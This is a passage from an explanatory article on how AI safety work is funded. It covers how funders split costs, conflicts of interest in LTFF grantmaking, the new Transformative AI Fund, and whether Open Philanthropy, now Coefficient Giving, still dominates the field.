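Lightcone Commons uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method of combining evaluators' judgements. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is distributing $12M and another $4M, they would pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards a $100,000 project. The larger funder cannot leave a popular project to the smaller one, and neither has to guess what the other will do. This deals with fungible donations, which the match had addressed only for a few months.

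The LTFF's managers kept the final say over their share and took part in the round themselves. Parikh argued that they should spend the money because donors had trusted these particular people. The fund had passed almost all of its applications to the platform, with the applicants' permission. Most of the money would go to projects trying to influence how advanced AI develops. Individuals, companies and charities could all apply.

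Sending the money through a platform that one of the managers had founded created a potential conflict of interest. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators, which would have been about $140,000 if the whole $2.8M had gone through it. A commenter welcomed this but thought the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

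The Transformative AI Fund is closer to what the Centre had wanted from a relaunched LTFF. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time, and Parikh advises. It accepts applications at any time, usually for less than $150,000, and expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. Its staff argue that the field will soon have more money than organisations able to use it, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether somebody tries to start an organisation. Unlike the LTFF, it does not support work on biological or nuclear risks unless AI is involved.

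The new fund still has the LTFF's legal problems because the Centre has to approve its grants. EA Funds says that the kinds of grant Parikh found difficult remain within its scope and that the Centre is working on better procedures for them. The new fund promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. It is starting with less money than the LTFF had in reserve in July 2023, when the LTFF considered itself short of money.

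### Is one funder still dominant?

In 2022, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants worth about $69M, and the LTFF made 135 worth about $5M. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away roughly $18M that year. Even if all of that had gone to AI safety, Open Philanthropy would have supplied about three-quarters of the three funders' total. These figures leave out the FTX Future Fund, which was briefly an alternative of similar size.

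In the autumn of 2023, Ville and Jona surveyed the remaining funders. They counted five new grantmaking bodies since the start of the year, four of which were committing $8.5M to $9.7M in total. It was unclear how much of that was new money, because some came from people who already gave to the field, such as Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $30M to $42M in 2023. Open Philanthropy planned to give $700M across all its causes, up from $650M.

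Ville and Jona also considered Stephen McAleese's estimate that the main funders connected with effective altruism would spend 30% less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. They thought spending would probably fall, but doubted it would fall that much, because the estimate seemed to understate Open Philanthropy's spending. One funder could account for much of the disagreement, which suggests that funding in the field was concentrated.

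The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving. It directed more than $1B in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It also more than doubled the amount that came from donors other than Good Ventures. Its funding is now more varied, but its own staff still advise on where the money goes. The total covers global health and other causes as well as AI, so comparing it with the $69M from 2022 doesn't show whether Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding has risen or fallen.

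The alternatives have grown too. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15M to $25M in its first round, two to four times what the LTFF recommended in the 11 months to March 2024, and planned another round about every three months. Its funders include Tallinn, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, several anonymous donors and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures. Moskovitz's participation does little to diversify the field's funding, but it lets people outside Coefficient Giving decide how some of his money is spent, which is what Zabel had wanted the match to do.

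An applicant with a small project is therefore better off in late 2026 than in 2023, with more places to apply and more people making the decisions. Their position could improve much further. The Transformative AI Fund's staff cite Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37B to $100B a year to what donors intend to give. If even a small part of that reaches AI safety, no single foundation is likely to dominate the field as Open Philanthropy did.

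Much of the new money would come from employees of AI companies, though, so the fund would have many donors whose wealth would rise and fall together. Zhang had warned in 2024 that AI companies already paid for a large part of technical safety research, and that people who hoped to work for them might be less willing to criticise them. He wanted the LTFF to support researchers who could speak more freely. Applicants may come to worry about offending donors with shares in the companies they study, instead of Open Philanthropy.
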